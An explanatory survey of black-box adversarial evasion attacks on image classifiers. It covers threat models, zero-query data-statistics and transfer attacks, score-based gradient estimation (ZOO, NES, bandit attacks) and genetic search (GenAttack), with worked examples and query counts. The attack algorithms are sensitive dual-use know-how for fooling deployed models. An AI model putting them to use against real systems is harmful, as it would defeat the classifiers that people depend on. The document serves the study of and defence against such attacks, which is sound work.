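# Black-box adversarial attacks that query the model and attacks that use only data statistics

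## What the attacker may see, know and change

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier labels it wrongly. The classifier may sort photographs by what they show, handwritten digits by their value or film reviews by their tone. A person would give the changed input the same label as before, and the classifier does not. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, files this under *evasion*: the attacker leaves the trained model alone and alters only what goes into it at the time of use. (Tampering with the training data is *poisoning*, a different subject.)

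In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each input feature would change the model's output. The attacker then moves the input along the gradient. In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot see the weights and must find a direction another way. One way is to send many test inputs to the model under attack, called the *target model*, and learn from its outputs. Another is to use the data. For example, an attacker who knows what the average 3 and the average 8 look like can use the difference between them to guess how to push a 3 towards an 8, without any contact with the target model.

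How well an attack that uses only data statistics compares with one that sends the model thousands of queries depends a lot on what counts as a small change to the input, a success and a query.

### The size of the change and the goal

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) say that a successful attack must make the classifier return a label the attacker wants and must change the input only slightly. Let f be the target model, x the original input, c(x) its true label and δ the change. An *untargeted attack* seeks any wrong label, f(x + δ) ≠ c(x). A *targeted attack* seeks a particular wrong label t, f(x + δ) = t. Targeted attacks are harder because only one label counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack on a ten-class model can succeed with any of nine.

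The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest allowed size of the change δ: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Sentences have no pixel values, so attacks on text classifiers need some other measure, such as the share of words replaced.

*Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2017) gives some typical numbers for attacks on classifiers of two standard image collections. MNIST holds grey handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, so its *dimension* d, the number of input features, is 784, and each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in ten classes, with d = 3,072 and values from 0 to 255. The L∞ budgets in the main comparisons were 0.3 for MNIST and 8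 for CIFAR-10. A budget of 8 is about 3% of the range of a colour value, but the L∞ norm allows an attacker to move all 3,072 values by 8 at once, which gives a change with a Euclidean length of about 443. The one-step attacks mostly came close to this maximum, while the best many-step attack stayed between 66 and 80 on average under the same L∞ budget. Two attacks with equal L∞ budgets can therefore differ severalfold in how much they change the image.

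Some attacks look for the smallest change that flips the label instead of working within a fixed budget, so the natural measure to report is the size of that change.

The budget is an imperfect substitute for requiring that a person would still give the image its original label. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any MNIST image solid grey, which is why Bhagoji and colleagues stopped at 0.4. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, that the work they surveyed assumes the true label survives the change, c(x + δ) = c(x). This assumption may fail when an attack pushes an input towards the average of another class. A 3 pushed far enough towards the average 8 may really become an 8, and the formula then counts the classifier's correct answer as a successful attack.

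The *success rate* is the share of attacked inputs that end with the label the attacker wanted, within the budget. Bhagoji and colleagues count over all the test images they attack, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack. Their simplest CIFAR-10 network labels only 81.4% of clean images correctly, so an untargeted attacker who changed nothing would score about 19% against it. A stricter version counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The two rates are close for accurate classifiers, as Bhagoji and colleagues say, but the first can make a weak attack on a weak classifier look considerably better than it is.

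### What counts as a query

A *query* is one input that the attacker sends to the target model, and whose answer the attacker sees, before the final attempt. Suya and colleagues draw the line in the same place. Bhagoji and colleagues have a more formal version, in which an attack is a rule A that takes every earlier input and answer and produces the next input:

xᵢ = A((x₁, q₁), …, (xᵢ₋₁, qᵢ₋₁))

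Here qᵢ is the answer to input xᵢ. The sequence starts from the original input and stops at the first xₖ that gets the wanted label, and k is the number of queries. On that count the winning input is itself a query. One more or less in 8,000 makes no difference, but an attacker who sends a single image and hopes for the best would have used one query by the formula and none by the definition of Suya and colleagues. (In practice Bhagoji and colleagues put such attacks in a separate zero-query class, so the disagreement is only on paper.)

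It also matters when the attacker queries the target model. Many attackers craft their inputs against a *surrogate model*, which they hold locally, and hope the inputs will fool the target too. Researchers call this effect *transfer*. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the transfer attacker "issues zero queries to the target during attack generation". Read literally, this allows earlier queries, made while building the surrogate. Mahmood and colleagues distinguish an "adaptive" attacker, who queries the target to label the surrogate's training data, from a "pure" attacker, who uses the original labels without querying the target. Only the pure attacker is *query-free* in the strict sense of sending the target nothing before the final input.

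### Four axes of access

Earlier surveys grouped attacks by method. Suya and colleagues instead grouped 164 attacks published between 2014 and 2023 along four axes, based on what the attacker must have.

| Axis | Settings, from least to most knowledge |
|---|---|
| Interactive queries | none; allowed |
| Detail of the answer | label only; scores for the top k classes; scores for all classes |
| Quality of the attacker's data | no overlap with the target's training distribution; partial overlap; complete overlap |
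| Quantity of the attacker's data | too little to train a useful model; enough |

Malware is an example of the no-queries setting. Its author wants it to get past the victim's detector but can't run the detector beforehand. At the other extreme, an attacker who owns a device containing the model in an encrypted enclave can query it without limit but never see the weights. Most cases fall in between, because services charge for queries or cap their rate, and a burst of near-identical inputs may look suspicious.

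An attacker with *label-only access* sees just the predicted class for each query, while one with *score access* sees class probabilities or equivalent numbers. A face-matching tool that reports only "match" or "no match" gives label-only access. Services with thousands of possible labels tend to return scores for only a handful of them, which is called the top-k setting. Even when k = 1, the attacker learns more than from a label alone, because the score changes as the input changes. Bhagoji and colleagues note that their untargeted score-based attack needs only the two highest probabilities, so it can still work when the service returns a short list.

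Suya and colleagues judge the quality of an attacker's data by how much its distribution overlaps with that of the training set. An attacker who photographs dogs and cats in much the same way as the people who built the training set has complete overlap, even without any of its images. They define quantity loosely, calling data "sufficient" if one can train a model on it that helps the attack. They suggest that an attacker might require a surrogate whose accuracy comes within some chosen margin of the target's.

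Pretrained models complicate the scheme, and the survey treats them as a further sub-axis. An attacker who downloads a published image classifier and runs the attack on it has collected no data but still benefits from the classifier's training data. Suya and colleagues rate this attacker's data as zero in quantity and equal in quality to that training data. They add that good public models are available mainly for image tasks and may be lacking in security-critical fields.

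The survey by Suya and colleagues combines four kinds of query access (no queries, or queries with one of three types of answer) with six states of the attacker's data. Its table lists no attacks for half of the 24 combinations. In eight of these twelve gaps, the attacker has plenty of data, but it matches the target's only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues think this may well be the most realistic situation, since anyone can gather roughly similar images from the internet but few people can sample from a company's private training distribution. They also found only one attack designed for top-k scores. The survey stops in 2023, so later work may have filled some of these gaps.

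One practical reason to prefer the axes is that sources define "black-box" differently. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) both define a black-box attacker as one who has only query access. Yet both list transfer attacks as black-box attacks, though a transfer attacker may have no query access and usually needs substantial other resources. NIST reserves "black-box" for attackers with minimal or no knowledge, and lists access to data distributed identically to the training data as a common assumption of *gray-box* attacks. By that standard, an attack built on the class averages of the target's own training set is not a black-box attack.

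### Attacks that send nothing

*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, a later version of work by Bhagoji, He and colleagues, groups random noise, differences of class means and transfer as zero-query attacks. These attacks have little in common except that they don't query the target model.

To attack with random noise, the attacker needs the input, the range of allowed values and a random number generator. The attacker draws a random direction, scales it to the budget and adds it to the input. There's no principled way to aim noise at a particular class, so it works only for untargeted attacks. It is mostly used as a baseline, because an attacker whose method can't beat noise has learned nothing useful about the classifier.

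A *data-statistics attack* computes the direction of its perturbation from summaries of the data, such as means, covariances or word frequencies, without using a trained model. The simplest uses the *difference of means*, the vector from the average of one class to the average of another. To compute it, the attacker needs at least partial access to the training or test data, or to similarly distributed data. The means take little storage. The ten class means of MNIST contain 7,840 numbers in total, whereas the four MNIST networks that Bhagoji and colleagues attacked have between about 509,000 and 4.8 million parameters each.

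A transfer attack needs a surrogate model whose weights the attacker can read. The attacker therefore needs either a suitable model to download or representative data and the means to train on it. The attack can be targeted. Its success depends on how closely the surrogate's decision boundaries resemble the target's, which the attacker cannot check without queries. *Contract And Conquer* stresses that such attacks are not guaranteed to succeed.

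An attacker who sends no queries may still know a great deal. Class means are the clearest example, because computing them requires labelled data from the task. One can compute an overall mean and covariance from unlabelled digits, but neither gives the direction from the 3s to the 8s. The attacker must also know which classes the target distinguishes and how it scales and crops its inputs, or the means will not match what the model receives. Similarly, finding which words are typical of spam requires messages already marked as spam.

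Transfer attacks make similar assumptions. In *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) observe that researchers studying query-free attacks usually assume the attacker knows the input resolution and label set, and usually train the surrogate on the same dataset as the target. They propose a setting without these assumptions, in which the attacker must perturb an image from an unknown dataset to fool an unknown model. Their attackers still have several other labelled datasets and models trained on them.

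In Suya and colleagues' grid, the difference of means clearly belongs in the cell for no queries, complete overlap and little data, but their table lists only surrogate-based attacks there. They mention that an attacker could compute sample statistics from a small dataset, but they list the one work they cite for this among the attacks that also send queries.

An attacker who queries the model relies on its outputs instead of data statistics. The score-based attack of Bhagoji and colleagues needs only a starting image and the scores the model returns, with no representative dataset or knowledge of the architecture. Label-only attacks usually also need a second image that the model already gives the label the attacker wants.

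### A two-feature example

A constructed example makes these quantities concrete. The numbers come from no real dataset, and they are small enough to check by hand.

Inputs have two features, x₁ and x₂, and belong to class A or class B with equal probability. Class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (2, 1). Within each class both features follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so that an input with a high x₁ nearly always has a high x₂ too. The best linear classifier for this problem has weights w = (5.79, −4.21), which take the correlation into account, and its boundary passes through (1, 0.5), halfway between the means. It computes the score

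s(x) = 5.79 (x₁ − 1) − 4.21 (x₂ − 0.5)

and returns B if the score is positive and A if it is negative. It labels about 91% of inputs correctly.

The input (0, 0), the centre of class A, has a score of −3.68. An attacker with full knowledge and an L∞ budget of ε can raise the score most by adding ε to x₁, which has a positive weight, and subtracting ε from x₂, which has a negative weight. This raises the score by ε × (5.79 + 4.21) = 10ε, so the smallest L∞ change that reaches the boundary is 0.368, in the direction (+1, −1). Any larger change in that direction flips the label to B. The shortest Euclidean distance to the boundary is 0.515, in the direction of w.

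An attacker who cannot read the weights has less information. If the model returns probabilities, a query at (0, 0) gives class B a probability of 2.5% and a query at (0.1, 0) gives it 4.3%, so the attacker learns that raising x₁ helps. If the model returns only labels, both queries return A and the attacker learns almost nothing from them. An attacker who sends no queries but has labelled samples from both classes can still estimate the two class means and the correlation.

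## Estimating gradients from scores

In the two-feature example, raising x₁ by 0.1 increased the probability of class B from 2.5% to 4.3%. An attacker who tests every feature this way can estimate the whole gradient and follow it much as a white-box attacker follows the real one. Such an attack is called *zeroth-order* because the attacker sees only the function's values and has to work out its slopes from them.

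### One feature at a time

Let f be a number that the attacker computes from the returned scores and wants to increase, such as the logarithm of a wrong label's probability. To find the slope of f along a direction u, the attacker sends one input a short distance h along u and another the same distance the opposite way, then computes the symmetric difference

(f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)) / 2h

If u changes only feature i, the central difference (f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)) / (2h) estimates the i-th entry of the gradient. The subtraction cancels the error from the curvature of f, so the remaining error shrinks with h², and halving h cuts it to a quarter. The one-sided version, (f(x + hu) − f(x)) / h, needs fewer queries, d + 1 for all d features, because it reuses f(x) for each one, but halving h only halves its error.

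A full symmetric estimate takes two queries per feature, or 2d in total. That is 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit, 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 536,406 for a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3. This classifier, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, is the usual target in this literature. These counts are for a single step of an attack. Bhagoji and colleagues took 40 steps on each MNIST digit and 10 on each CIFAR-10 image, which required 62,720 and 61,440 queries per image.

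With two features, four queries are enough. The score s(x) in the example is the logarithm of B's probability divided by A's, so an attacker who sees the probabilities can compute it. With h = 0.1, the attacker queries (0.1, 0), (−0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), and the model gives B probabilities of about 4.3%, 1.4%, 1.6% and 3.7%. Before rounding, these convert to scores of −3.106, −4.264, −4.106 and −3.264. The two symmetric differences are

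(−3.106 + 4.264) / 0.2 = 5.79 and (−4.106 + 3.264) / 0.2 = −4.21

These are exactly the classifier's weights, because s is linear and has no curvature to cause an error. The attacker adds 0.37 to x₁ and subtracts 0.37 from x₂. This raises the score by 3.70, from −3.68 to just above zero, so the classifier returns B and the attacker has matched the white-box attack with four queries.

### ZOO: a few pixels per step

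Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made this workable on large images by never estimating the whole gradient at once. They started from a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that produces the target label. Their version minimises

‖x − x₀‖₂² + c · max{ maxᵢ≠ₜ log Fᵢ(x) − log Fₜ(x), −κ }

Here x₀ is the original image, Fᵢ(x) is the probability the model returns for class i, and t is the label the attacker wants. The first term keeps the change to the image small. The second measures how far t's probability is below that of the most likely other class, and the constant c sets their relative weight. Chen and colleagues set κ to 0, so the second term stops decreasing once t is as likely as that class.

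The original white-box attack used logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities. Chen and colleagues replaced them with log-probabilities and found this essential, because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class and very little on the others. Bhagoji and colleagues had the same problem when they used the probability of the true class. They needed a probe of 1.0 on MNIST, the whole range from black to white, because a smaller change to one pixel left the returned probability unchanged. With differences of log-probabilities, a probe of 0.01 was enough.

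ZOO minimises its loss by *coordinate descent*. At each iteration the attacker picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates the slope for each with two queries, and updates only those values. An iteration therefore takes 256 queries, whatever the size of the image. The update rule is Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps a running average of past slopes for each coordinate. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as slope and needs only one more query for the whole batch, but Adam was usually faster and made smaller changes to the image.

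On small images the results were close to the white-box attack's. Untargeted attacks succeeded on every image, with a mean L2 change of 1.50 on MNIST (against 1.48 for the white-box attack) and 0.20 on CIFAR-10 (against 0.18). But the attack needed many queries. Chen and colleagues report iterations and running times rather than queries, but 3,000 iterations at 256 queries each come to 768,000 queries for one MNIST digit at one value of c. They tried up to nine values, although a run could stop early. A full run at one value takes over ten times as many queries as Bhagoji and colleagues used on a digit, partly because ZOO looks for the smallest change, while their attack only had to keep the change within a set limit.

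For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues searched over a small noise image of 32 × 32 × 3 values and enlarged it to 299 × 299 before adding it to the photograph, which cut the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. With a limit of 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images. The mean L2 change was 1.20, about three times the white-box attack's 0.37.

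A small search space may contain no adversarial example, so Chen and colleagues used a *hierarchical* search, which starts with coarse noise and moves to a finer grid once progress slows. They tested it on a photograph of a bagel for which even an untargeted attack had failed on the 32 × 32 grid. The model assigned a probability of 97.0% to "bagel" and 0.0006% to their target class, "grand piano". They enlarged the grid to 64 × 64 at iteration 2,000 and to 128 × 128 at iteration 10,000, and sampled more pixels from regions where the noise had already changed most. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the hierarchy it failed, and without the weighted sampling it took 17,403 iterations. This test used only one image, so it doesn't show how often the hierarchy matters.

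### Groups of features

Bhagoji and colleagues reduced the number of queries by probing many features together. They split the d features at random into groups of k, then raised and lowered all the features in a group at once. The symmetric difference, divided by k, is the average slope within the group, and they used that average as the estimate for each feature in the group. Estimating the full gradient then takes two queries per group, or about 2d/k in all.

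The paper is inconsistent about this count. It describes groups of seven on MNIST as 112 queries, "down from 784", but those are the numbers of groups and of features. The two-sided formula needs 224 queries, down from 1,568. (Elsewhere the paper charges 196 queries for groups of eight, which is the two-sided count.)

Grouping loses information when slopes within a group have opposite signs. The two-feature example is an extreme case. If the attacker groups x₁ with x₂, the average of 5.79 and −4.21 is 0.79, so both features appear to need raising. A step in the direction (+1, +1) raises the score by only 1.58 per unit, so the attacker would have to move each feature by 2.33 instead of 0.37 to reach the boundary. The loss was milder on MNIST, where groups of seven cut the one-step success rate from 93% to 63%. An attacker who has representative data can replace random groups with better directions,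 such as the principal components of the images.

### Random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, probed every pixel at once. Their attack uses *natural evolution strategies* (NES), a general method for optimising a function without derivatives. The attacker draws n random directions u₁, …, uₙ, with each entry from a standard normal distribution, and computes

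g = (1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

F is the probability of the target class and σ sets the size of the probe. Each term is a random direction multiplied by the measured slope of F along it. Strictly, the sum estimates the gradient of F averaged over small random noise around x, which is nearly the gradient of F itself when σ is small.

The attacker queries the model in *antithetic pairs*, at x + σuᵢ and x − σuᵢ, to remove the part of the score common to both. With unpaired queries, the attacker would multiply every random direction by roughly the same large number, F(x), and with few directions the result would be mostly noise.

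The attacker then moves every pixel by a fixed amount η in the direction given by the sign of g, and clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. This is *projected gradient descent*, the usual white-box attack, with the estimate in place of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001, η = 0.01 and an L∞ limit of ε = 0.05 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

They attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target class. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries. They list a population size of 50. Their text includes both members of each pair in that number, so each step takes 50 queries, but following their pseudocode would take 100. The median therefore corresponds to about 230 steps according to the text, or about 115 according to the pseudocode.

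Ilyas and colleagues say their method, NES, needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation. They say they didn't compare it directly with ZOO because the two attacks use different norms and ZOO ran for a fixed number of iterations. ZOO's attack on the bagel image took over 300 times the median number of queries for NES, but Chen and colleagues had chosen that image because it was hard to attack. NES plausibly needs far fewer queries, but these experiments don't establish how many fewer.

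### How much of the gradient the queries capture

Suppose the attacker measures the slope exactly along q random directions that are all at right angles and have length 1. Call the true gradient g. The best estimate from these measurements is the projection

ĝ = (g·u₁)u₁ + … + (g·u_q)u_q

and by Pythagoras its squared length is the sum of the squares (g·uᵢ)². If the attacker had measured all d directions, the squares would add up to ‖g‖², the full squared length. The directions are random, so none has a larger expected share than another, and each contributes ‖g‖²/d on average. The expected share from q directions is therefore

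E‖ĝ‖² / ‖g‖² = q/d

The cosine of the angle between ĝ and g equals ‖ĝ‖/‖g‖, or about √(q/d). For Inception-v3, with d = 268,203 and q = 100, the cosine is 0.019, so the estimate is about 89 degrees from the true gradient. Doubling the cosine takes four times as many directions, and reaching 0.5 would take d/4, or about 67,000 directions and 134,000 queries. NES uses random directions, which are nearly at right angles to each other in so many dimensions, so the formula remains a good approximation when q is far below d.

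The derivation also applies to q randomly chosen pixels, since single-pixel directions are at right angles to each other too. By this measure, random directions capture no more of the gradient than ZOO's coordinates, but they make the slope easier to measure. A Gaussian probe that changes each pixel by about σ has a Euclidean length of about σ√d, over 500 times that of a probe that changes one pixel by σ. The typical difference between the two returned scores is larger by the same factor.

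Estimating the gradient with random directions takes 2q queries per step, whatever the size of the image, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*. But the formula also shows that each step captures a smaller share of the gradient as d grows.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, argue that an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient can hardly do better than NES. They prove that NES approximates the least-squares estimate, which is optimal in that situation. But their explicit bound is weak at practical sizes. For 100 queries and d = 300,000, it limits the gap between the two estimates' inner products with the gradient to 1.25 ‖g‖², although that gap can never exceed ‖g‖².

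### Why weak steps succeed

A direction almost at right angles to the gradient can still be useful because the L∞ budget allows a large total change. An attacker who moves all 268,203 values by 0.05 makes a change with a Euclidean length of about 26. The white-box attack in *ZOO* flipped Inception-v3's label with an average L2 change of only 0.37, about 1/70 of that length. If the slope stayed constant, a direction whose cosine with the gradient is 1/70, or 0.014, would therefore reach the boundary within the budget. One estimate from 100 directions has a cosine of 0.019, and taking the signs of its entries reduces that by roughly a fifth, to 0.015.

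This calculation indicates only the rough scale, because slopes change over such a distance, the 0.37 is an average for untargeted attacks, and targeted attacks usually have further to go. Attackers therefore take short steps and estimate the gradient again after each one. Over T steps, the components along the gradient add up in proportion to T, while the other components point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so their combined length grows only with √T. If the gradient keeps its direction, the total movement after 100 steps, each estimated from 100 directions, has a cosine of about 0.19 with it, the same as a single estimate from 10,000 directions. If the gradient turns, later steps can follow it.

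The attacker can also choose how to divide the queries between steps. In the extreme case, each step uses one random direction and one pair of queries, a method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. Bhagoji and colleagues tried it on MNIST and found it much more sensitive to the probe size and step size than their own method.

*Prior Convictions* directly tests how accurate a gradient has to be. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry took one sign step of L∞ size 0.05 on 1,000 ImageNet images. They gave a random 20% of the pixel values the correct sign and set the rest at random, so about 60% of all signs were right. This fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images, because Inception-scale images have so many pixel values. The directions in this test were much more accurate than a single NES estimate, so the result supports the argument about accumulated steps more than the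 one about a single step.

### Reusing earlier estimates

An NES attacker discards its gradient estimate after each step and starts again from scratch. This is wasteful because the last gradient is a good predictor of the next one. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack.

Their attack keeps a running guess v of the gradient and corrects it with two queries at a time. With a random direction u, the attacker compares the loss L at two points and updates

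v ← v + a · [L(x + b(v + ru)) − L(x + b(v − ru))] / (rb) · u

where a is the learning rate, b the probe size and r the amount of exploration. If leaning the guess towards u gives a higher loss than leaning it away, v moves towards u. The image then takes a step along v, and v carries over to the next round. The formula shown is the simplest version, for L2 attacks. The L∞ version has a different update that keeps each entry of v between −1 and 1. The name comes from *bandit* problems, in which a player learns the result of the action taken and nothing about the alternatives.

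The second saving comes from tiling. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so the attacker keeps one value of v for each tile of 6 × 6 pixels, which cuts the number of unknowns by a factor of about 36. By the q/d rule, the same number of directions then gives an estimate whose cosine with the tiled gradient is about six times as high. The cosine with the full gradient rises less, because averaging over tiles loses some detail.

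Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry compared the attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Their query counts in the table are means over successful attacks only, except ZOO's, which is the query limit.

| Attack on Inception-v3 | Goal | Norm and budget | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | untargeted | L2, no fixed budget (mean change 1.20) | at most 384,000 | 88.9% |
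| NES, original experiment | targeted | L∞, 0.05 | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| NES, rerun in *Prior Convictions* | untargeted | L∞, budget not stated | 1,735 | 77.8% |
| Bandit, reuse only | untargeted | L∞, budget not stated | 1,781 | 88.4% |
| Bandit, reuse and tiles | untargeted | L∞, budget not stated | 1,117 | 95.4% |
| NES, rerun in *Prior Convictions* | untargeted | L2, budget not stated | 2,938 | 65.6% |
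| Bandit, reuse and tiles | untargeted | L2, budget not stated | 1,858 | 84.5% |

Each attack's average query count covers only the images it succeeds on, which hides part of the bandit attack's gain. Under L∞, the bandit attack with reuse alone averaged 1,781 queries against 1,735 for NES, but its average includes harder images on which NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack averaged 1,214 queries with reuse alone and 703 with both reuse and tiles.

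The advantage mostly held on two other ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16, where the bandit attack averaged 722 and 370 queries under L∞. The one exception was VGG16 under L2, where the bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images and NES on 11.6%, although the paper says its method "consistently outperforms NES".

### Where gradient estimation breaks down

All these attacks depend on small differences between scores. If each score has an independent error of size s, the symmetric difference has an error of about s/(√2·h), which grows as the probe shrinks. A larger probe reduces this error but increases the error from curvature.

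Suppose the model in the two-feature example rounds its scores to whole percentages. With h = 0.1, the four scores become 4%, 1%, 2% and 4%, and the attacker estimates the weights as 7.1 and −3.6. The sizes are wrong, but the signs are right, so the sign step still works. With h = 0.001, all four scores become 2%, and the estimated gradient is zero. A larger probe also works better when a defender adds noise to the scores.

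The input may be rounded as well. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, so neighbouring levels differ by 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker has to send such a file, rounding removes ZOO's probe of 0.0001. The first NES probe at σ = 0.001 would change the level of only about 5% of the pixels.

Sun and colleagues encountered both kinds of rounding when they attacked DeepSeek-OCR, an open-weight model that turns an image of a page into text. The model returned no scores, so they used the similarity between the altered page's text and the original's as a score. Their system rounded each image to 256 levels and compressed it as a JPEG, which can erase small probes, so they needed larger ones. In their pilot, none of the nine completed untargeted attacks reduced the similarity to 0.05, their threshold for success, and targeted rewriting also failed. Some demonstration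 pages did produce repeated and truncated text. Random-direction estimates can evidently damage such a model's output, but nine pages are too few to show how reliably.

The attacker's own formula can also flatten the output. ZOO normally keeps pixel values in range by passing them through a smooth S-shaped function. Most MNIST pixels are near black or white, where that function is almost level, so the estimated gradients vanished. Chen and colleagues clipped the pixel values instead. When the model's output barely changes near the original image, taking a small random step before the first estimate can help.

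Targeted attacks are harder when the model returns scores only for its top few classes, because the target class may not be among them, leaving the attacker no score to increase. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from an image of the target class. They repeatedly move it towards the original image, only as far as the target class stays on the returned list, and use NES steps to raise that class's probability again. With only the top class and its score visible, the attack on Inception-v3 succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries, more than four times as many as with all scores visible at the same L∞ budget of 0.05.

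### What has changed since

More recent work has moved gradient estimation out of pixel space. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts six score-based attacks, including NES and the bandit attack, to work inside a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in stages. The method converts the original image into the generator's compact internal representation, lets the generator rebuild it, and uses the target's scores to adjust the representation after each stage. With 720 queries per image, the basic version of the method reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers to 12.1%.

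That is fewer than the bandit attack's 1,117 queries, but the two attacks perform different tasks. The bandit attack must keep the image within a fixed distance of the original. Chen, Cheng and colleagues limit the size of each change to the internal representation but set no norm limit on the final change to the pixels, so their attack can alter textures or shapes as long as the image still looks natural.

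The other change is that some later attacks don't estimate the gradient's size, or don't estimate the gradient at all. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) lists random search and gradient estimation as the two common ways to use scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), also a paper about a defence, describes later attacks including SignHunter, which looks only for the sign of each gradient entry, and a random search that tries square patches of noise. It says the most powerful score-based attacks need only dozens of queries, but this is a general remark about the field, not a count at a stated query budget.

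## Genetic and random search

The simplest way to use scores without estimating a gradient is to change the input at random, query the model with the result, and keep the change if the score improves.

### Searching the corners

The best L∞ attack on a linear classifier, as in the two-feature example, moves every feature by the full ε. Something similar holds for neural networks. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 adversarial examples from a strong white-box attack and found that 70% of the changes were exactly +ε or −ε. The attacker can therefore limit the search to the corners of the budget, where every feature changes by +ε or −ε.

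The two-feature example has four corners. With a budget of 0.4 and the input at (0, 0), they give these scores:

| Change to (x₁, x₂) | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (+0.4, +0.4) | −3.05 | A |
| (+0.4, −0.4) | 0.32 | B |
| (−0.4, +0.4) | −7.68 | A |
| (−0.4, −0.4) | −4.32 | A |

Only (+, −) succeeds, so a random sign pattern works one time in four. An attacker who sees scores can do better by flipping one sign at a time. From the worst corner, (−, +), flipping the first sign raises the score to −3.05 and then flipping the second raises it to 0.32, so the attack takes three queries.

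Guessing whole patterns stops working as the number of features grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners. Many of them may succeed, but a random one very rarely will. If the gradient g is constant, a random corner moves the input along the gradient's direction by

Σᵢ ±ε gᵢ / ‖g‖

This sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε, however large d is, because its positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The best corner can move the input by up to ε√d. On Inception-v3, the white-box attack in *ZOO* needed an average L2 change of 0.37. For the sum to reach 0.37 with ε = 0.05, a random corner would have to land 7.4 standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in 15 trillion tries. The attacker therefore needs to build on partial successes and propose changes whose effects don't cancel.

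### GenAttack

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, built on partial successes with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate images and breeds new ones from the best. Their attack is targeted. It measures the *fitness* of an image x as

F(x) = log fₜ(x) − log Σⱼ≠ₜ fⱼ(x)

where fₜ(x) is the probability of the target class t. With only two classes, this is the score s from the two-feature example. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the attack runs as follows:

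1. The attacker makes six copies of the original image and adds random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. The attacker queries all six and computes their fitness.
3. If the model gives the fittest image the label t, the attack stops. Otherwise that image passes unchanged into the next generation.
4. For each of the other five places, the attacker draws two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(F/τ). A lower τ favours the fittest images more strongly.
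5. In the *crossover*, the child takes each pixel value from one parent or the other at random.
6. In the *mutation*, each of the child's values has a 5% chance of receiving further noise of up to ε in either direction.
7. The attacker clips every value to within ε of the original and returns to step 2, unless the attack has reached its limit of 100,000 queries.

The crossover is supposed to favour the fitter parent, but the printed formula does the opposite for most of the attack. The first parent supplies a fraction F₁/(F₁ + F₂) of the pixels, and fitness is negative while the target class has less than half the probability. With fitnesses of −1 and −3, the fitter parent would supply only a quarter of the pixels. A working version needs positive numbers in place of F₁ and F₂, such as the selection probabilities from step 4.

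Alzantot and colleagues tried several population sizes on 20 images and found that larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries in total. They chose a population of six as a compromise.

For ImageNet, they evolved a smaller noise image and enlarged it to the size of the photograph, much as ZOO does. (They give the smaller size only as 96, presumably a 96 × 96 grid.) They also started with more frequent mutations, each up to 40% of the budget, and reduced both the frequency and the size by a tenth whenever 100 generations passed without improvement. These two changes cut the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081.

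### The comparison with ZOO

Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, with a random target class for each image. They reported the median number of queries over successful attacks.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | GenAttack | ZOO | Claimed ratio of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 100%, 996 queries | 98%, 2,118,222 queries | 2,126 |
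| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 96.5%, 804 queries | 93.3%, 2,064,798 queries | 2,568 |
| ImageNet (Inception-v3), 0.05 | 100%, 11,081 queries | 18%, 2,611,456 queries | 237 |

(The counts in the last row give 236.)
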